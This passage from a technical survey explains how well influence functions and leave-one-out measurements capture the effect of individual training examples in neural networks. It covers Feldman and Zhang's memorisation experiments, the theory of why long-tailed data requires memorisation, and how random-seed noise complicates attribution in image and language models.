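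Later tests were less favourable. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were reasonably accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In some networks they were accurate only if training had used weight decay, and their accuracy varied greatly between test points. The role of weight decay fits the theory, since a penalty on the parameters adds curvature in directions that would otherwise be flat.

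Bae, Ng and colleagues asked what the damped formula does compute, in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022). They separated its disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- The trained network has usually not reached a minimum.
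- The formula replaces the response to deletion by a straight line.
- The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the influence function is often a good approximation to the solution of a different problem. Starting from the trained network, one raises the loss on example i while paying a cost for changing the predictions on the training data and a further cost, (δ/2)‖w − ŵ‖², for moving the parameters. The cost for predictions is smallest at the current ones, whether or not training has converged. To first order, the solution is

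ŵ + (1/n)(G + δI)⁻¹gᵢ,

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network's outputs and so has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

This answer can help to find training examples that support a prediction, but it is a poor basis for estimating the generalisation gap. The result depends on the user's choice of δ, and for the fully trained coin, δ = 1 would halve the estimate. The estimate also has a ceiling, as in logistic regression. In a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, nG includes example i's own contribution, so the estimated self-influence gᵢᵀ(nG + nδI)⁻¹gᵢ is at most e^L − 1, where L is the training loss on that example. If a network has fitted every training image to a loss of 0.001, the estimated gap cannot exceed about 0.001, however badly the network does on new images.

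## What leave-one-out measurements on neural networks have found

Influence functions can fail on networks that fit their training data closely, so measuring the effect of leaving examples out requires either retraining without them or using a model that has an exact formula for the effect.

### Exact leave-one-out error for very wide networks

Bachmann and colleagues used an exact formula. As a network's width goes to infinity, its tangent kernel stops changing during training, and gradient descent on the squared loss becomes a form of linear regression. The leverage formula then applies. If K is the tangent kernel on the training inputs and λ the penalty, the leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹. As λ goes to zero, the training residual and 1 − hᵢ both vanish in proportion to λ, so λ cancels from their ratio. If K is invertible, the left-out residual on example i is

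(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where y is the vector of training labels. One matrix inversion replaces n training runs.

For a five-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to the test values even at about 500 examples, and closer at 20,000. The leave-one-out values also matched the test values, which no uniform stability bound could do, when Bachmann and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. In this experiment they compared each left-out prediction with the image's true label, because using the corrupted labels would have estimated the error on equally corrupted new data.

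Leave-one-out error also reproduced double descent, in which test error peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. Bachmann and colleagues used networks with a fixed random hidden layer and trained only the output weights, on 5,000 MNIST digits in two classes. Leave-one-out and test error both peaked at a width of about 5,000. The leverage formula, which divides each residual by 1 − hᵢ, explains the peak. Just below that threshold, the n leverages sum to n − 1, so 1 − hᵢ is only 1/n on average and the division greatly magnifies the residuals. If the kernel's eigenvectors point in random directions, the leave-one-out loss at the peak typically grows at least in proportion to n. The proof makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs. With random labels on 2,000 digits, the leave-one-out loss still peaked, although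 test accuracy stayed at chance for every width.

To study ordinary trained networks, Bachmann and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new output layer for each using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Test accuracy | Leave-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.5% | 71.3% |

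The theory predicts this agreement. The lower layers never trained on the CIFAR-10 images, so leaving an image out when training the output layer removes all of its influence. The result doesn't show that the same shortcut would work for a network whose lower layers had trained on those images.

### Retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured self-influence by retraining whole networks. They call it memorisation and define it as the probability that a network labels a training image correctly when trained on the full dataset, minus that probability when the image is left out. This is self-influence under deletion, using the error rate as the loss and averaging over the random choices in training.

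Estimating self-influence directly for 50,000 images, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data and tested every network on every image. For each image, they compared the accuracy of the networks that had trained on it with the accuracy of those that hadn't. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on a given image and 1,200 don't, so the standard error is at most 0.017. The other images are included at random in both groups, so their effects average out. However, the estimate is for training on 70 per cent of the data, and self-influence is probably somewhat lower with the full dataset, which contains more images similar to any given one.

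They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent had a value of at least 0.3. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary less. Images with values near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those with values near 0 were mostly typical.

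Removing the memorised 32 per cent of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so the memorised images were not mostly useless. Removing the random set did less harm because it contains many typical images, and the network can learn the same things from similar images that remain.

Feldman and Zhang also used the same networks to measure how each training image affects each test image. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of correctly labelling a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2 per cent of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all of the drop came from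 the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

Part of this benefit comes from how the dataset was assembled. When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and new photographs would seldom have such a close match. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

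Feldman and Zhang also tested refitting only the output layer. They trained ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, froze the lower layers, and fitted 4,000 new output layers to random subsets. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 images had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The frozen layers had already learned from the images that each subset left out. The agreement in Bachmann and colleagues' table therefore applies to features learned from other data, and is not evidence that the method works on the data used to learn the features.

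### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner must memorise some examples to be accurate when the data contain many rare subgroups. A class such as "bird" includes many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. Suppose a learner cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has seen a member of that subgroup. In a training set of n examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. The learner cannot tell whether such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of the population, in which case its label is worth knowing, or is so rare that it will probably never appear again.

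In one of Feldman's cases, half the population belongs to n/2 uncommon subgroups, each with frequency 1/n, and the other half to n²/2 very rare ones, each with frequency 1/n². About 0.18n training examples are then the only ones from their uncommon subgroup, and about 0.50n are the only ones from their very rare subgroup. A lone example therefore has a 27 per cent chance of coming from an uncommon subgroup, where memorising its label is useful. Memorising a label from a very rare subgroup adds almost nothing to accuracy, but the learner can't distinguish the two kinds. With two possible labels, a learner that guesses at random for all these subgroups instead of memorising their labels loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy.

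In general, getting a lone example wrong adds to the population risk the expected frequency of its subgroup, given that the subgroup appeared once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. Feldman evaluates this for Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are alone in their subgroup. With ten equally likely labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and failing to memorise the lone examples adds about 7 points. If no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n, the cost almost disappears. The argument also covers mislabelled examples, as long as the label given is still more likely to be right than any other.

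The image pairs that Feldman and Zhang found fit this account, since many memorised images helped the network classify only one or two test images. The pairs don't show that memorisation itself was necessary, because removing an image also removes whatever the network could have learned from it without memorising it. A stricter test would keep the image and prevent the network from memorising it.

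Differentially private training comes closer to that test. It limits how much any one example can change the probability of any training outcome, which enforces a form of uniform stability. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, cited by Feldman, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. But private training also adds noise, which may account for part of the loss.

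According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Large effects on some examples, a smaller average

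A learner that fits whatever label a lone example carries cannot be uniformly stable, but it can still be stable on average. In the Zipf example with ten labels, the best learner has a self-influence of 0.9 on the 17 per cent of examples that are alone in their subgroup and zero on the rest. The average is 0.15, which is also its generalisation gap. (Feldman's lemma relating the two prints the difference between the errors with the wrong sign.)

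The measured average can be large. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on 70 per cent of the images labelled 72.3 per cent of the test images correctly. If they fitted nearly all of their training images, as such networks usually do, their average self-influence was about 0.28. Networks with that level of on-average stability can still make useful predictions, but their stability doesn't explain why.

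Feldman also shows that choosing a learner by its stability bound can lead to a worse model. Memorising the label of one more lone example lowers the training error by at most 1/n and raises a valid bound on the generalisation gap by about as much. The bound on population risk therefore doesn't improve, even though the model may now classify the rest of that example's subgroup correctly. No bound computed from the sample alone can reflect this benefit, because the sample doesn't show which lone examples represent subgroups that will appear again.

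### Telling an example's effect from the seed's

Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of networks because training is noisy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds can differ by more than 1 percentage point in test accuracy, even after long training. These differences were mostly due to chance on particular test images. Of 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs each, the one that did best on half of the test set was not above average on the other half. So the seed can change the prediction on an individual image while leaving the population risk almost unchanged. The effect of leaving out an image is much less noisy when averaged over many images than when measured for only one.

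Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of leaving out a single training image stands out from this noise. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, left out each image in turn, and measured the change in loss on every test image. They trained a small convolutional network ten times on each training set and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, where a small value means noise alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

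| What varied between runs | Mean p-value, MNIST | Mean p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Pure noise should give an average of 0.5 in a well-calibrated test, so 0.692 suggests that the test is imperfect. The comparison between rows is more informative and suggests that the initial parameters are the larger source of noise. Larger models were also noisier. When only the batches varied, adding a third convolutional layer raised the MNIST value from 0.025 to 0.370.

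These results concern the effect of one image on another. Self-influence, the effect of a training image on the network's prediction for that same image, is often much larger, so it is easier to detect. If leaving an image out lowers the chance of labelling it correctly from 0.9 to 0.4, about six runs with the image and six without it are enough to make the effect twice its standard error. If the chance falls only from 0.81 to 0.80, reaching the same ratio takes about 13,000 runs of each kind.

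Removing more data strengthens the signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random halves of their data, with 20 to 40 seeds for each half. They calculated λ, the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of data. With R runs per subset, perfect predictions of the average effect could reach a correlation of at most 1/√(1 + λ/R).

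| Model and data | Seed variance ÷ data variance | Highest correlation, 1 run | Highest correlation, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, questions about text (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A low correlation between predictions and retraining results can reflect noise in the retrained models as well as errors in the predictions. Vary and colleagues estimated this noise from as few as two seeds per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

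Noise from the seed is far larger relative to the effect of a single training image. If the effects of the training images add up, a typical image's squared effect is 4/n times the variance between random halves of the training set. On CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000, the seed noise would be about 200 times as large as one training image's typical effect on a test image.

Researchers deal with this noise in several ways, which measure different things:

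- **Fixing the seed.** Two runs with the same initial parameters and batches differ only because of the missing example. The difference is a real effect of leaving it out, but only for that seed. Another seed may reverse its sign.
- **Averaging over seeds.** This estimates the expected effect, the quantity in the exchange identity. Using the same seeds with and without the example reduces the number of runs needed, provided that the paired networks stay similar.
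- **Removing groups.** This measures a combined effect. Because similar examples overlap in what they teach, dividing the total by the group's size does not give the effect of leaving out one example. Feldman and Zhang could recover individual effects because their subsets overlapped at random.

Another option is to remove the data and continue training from the finished model. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) reports good agreement between its estimates and this kind of retraining, including for a network with 100 per cent training accuracy. Continuing from the finished model avoids most of the noise from initial parameters, but it may underestimate self-influence compared with training from scratch without the data. If the network already fits every remaining image almost perfectly, the gradients are tiny, so further training does little to undo what the network learned from the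 removed image.

### Language models

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the subset method to text. It defines a document's memorisation as the average performance on that document of models trained on it, minus the average for models that were not. The subtraction matters because a model can complete a common phrase or a predictable list without having seen the document. The definition is still used, for example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026). According to a survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models and found the strongest memorisation in unconventional text, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual documents. Similarly, in images, atypical examples had the largest self-influence.

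Seed noise also affects language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was repeated with only the seed changed, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance of the benchmark scores. In Vary and colleagues' table, the two language models have much lower noise ratios than the image network. One likely reason is that all the language model runs started from the same pretrained model, whereas the image networks started from different random parameters.

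Applying these measurements to pretraining would be risky, because a model may see most texts only once in pretraining, whereas Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three epochs and BERT for twenty. In a single pass over distinct texts, each batch is new to the model when SGD reaches it, so the loss just before the update gives an unbiased estimate of the current model's population risk without retraining.

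A text can still have self-influence on the final model, and the amount depends partly on when the text was used in training. In the earlier example of a single pass through 100 coin tosses, the last seven tosses contribute more than half of the total self-influence. A language model's step size usually shrinks towards the end of training, which would reduce the effect of the last texts. A study of single-pass training would therefore need to record when each text was used, because the average effect could be small even if the effects on recent or unusual texts were large.

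Repeated text also causes difficulty, as duplicate photographs did for the exchange identity. A model may reproduce a passage that appears a hundred times in its training data, yet deleting one copy would show almost no self-influence. Testing whether the model learned the passage from that data would require removing all hundred copies together.
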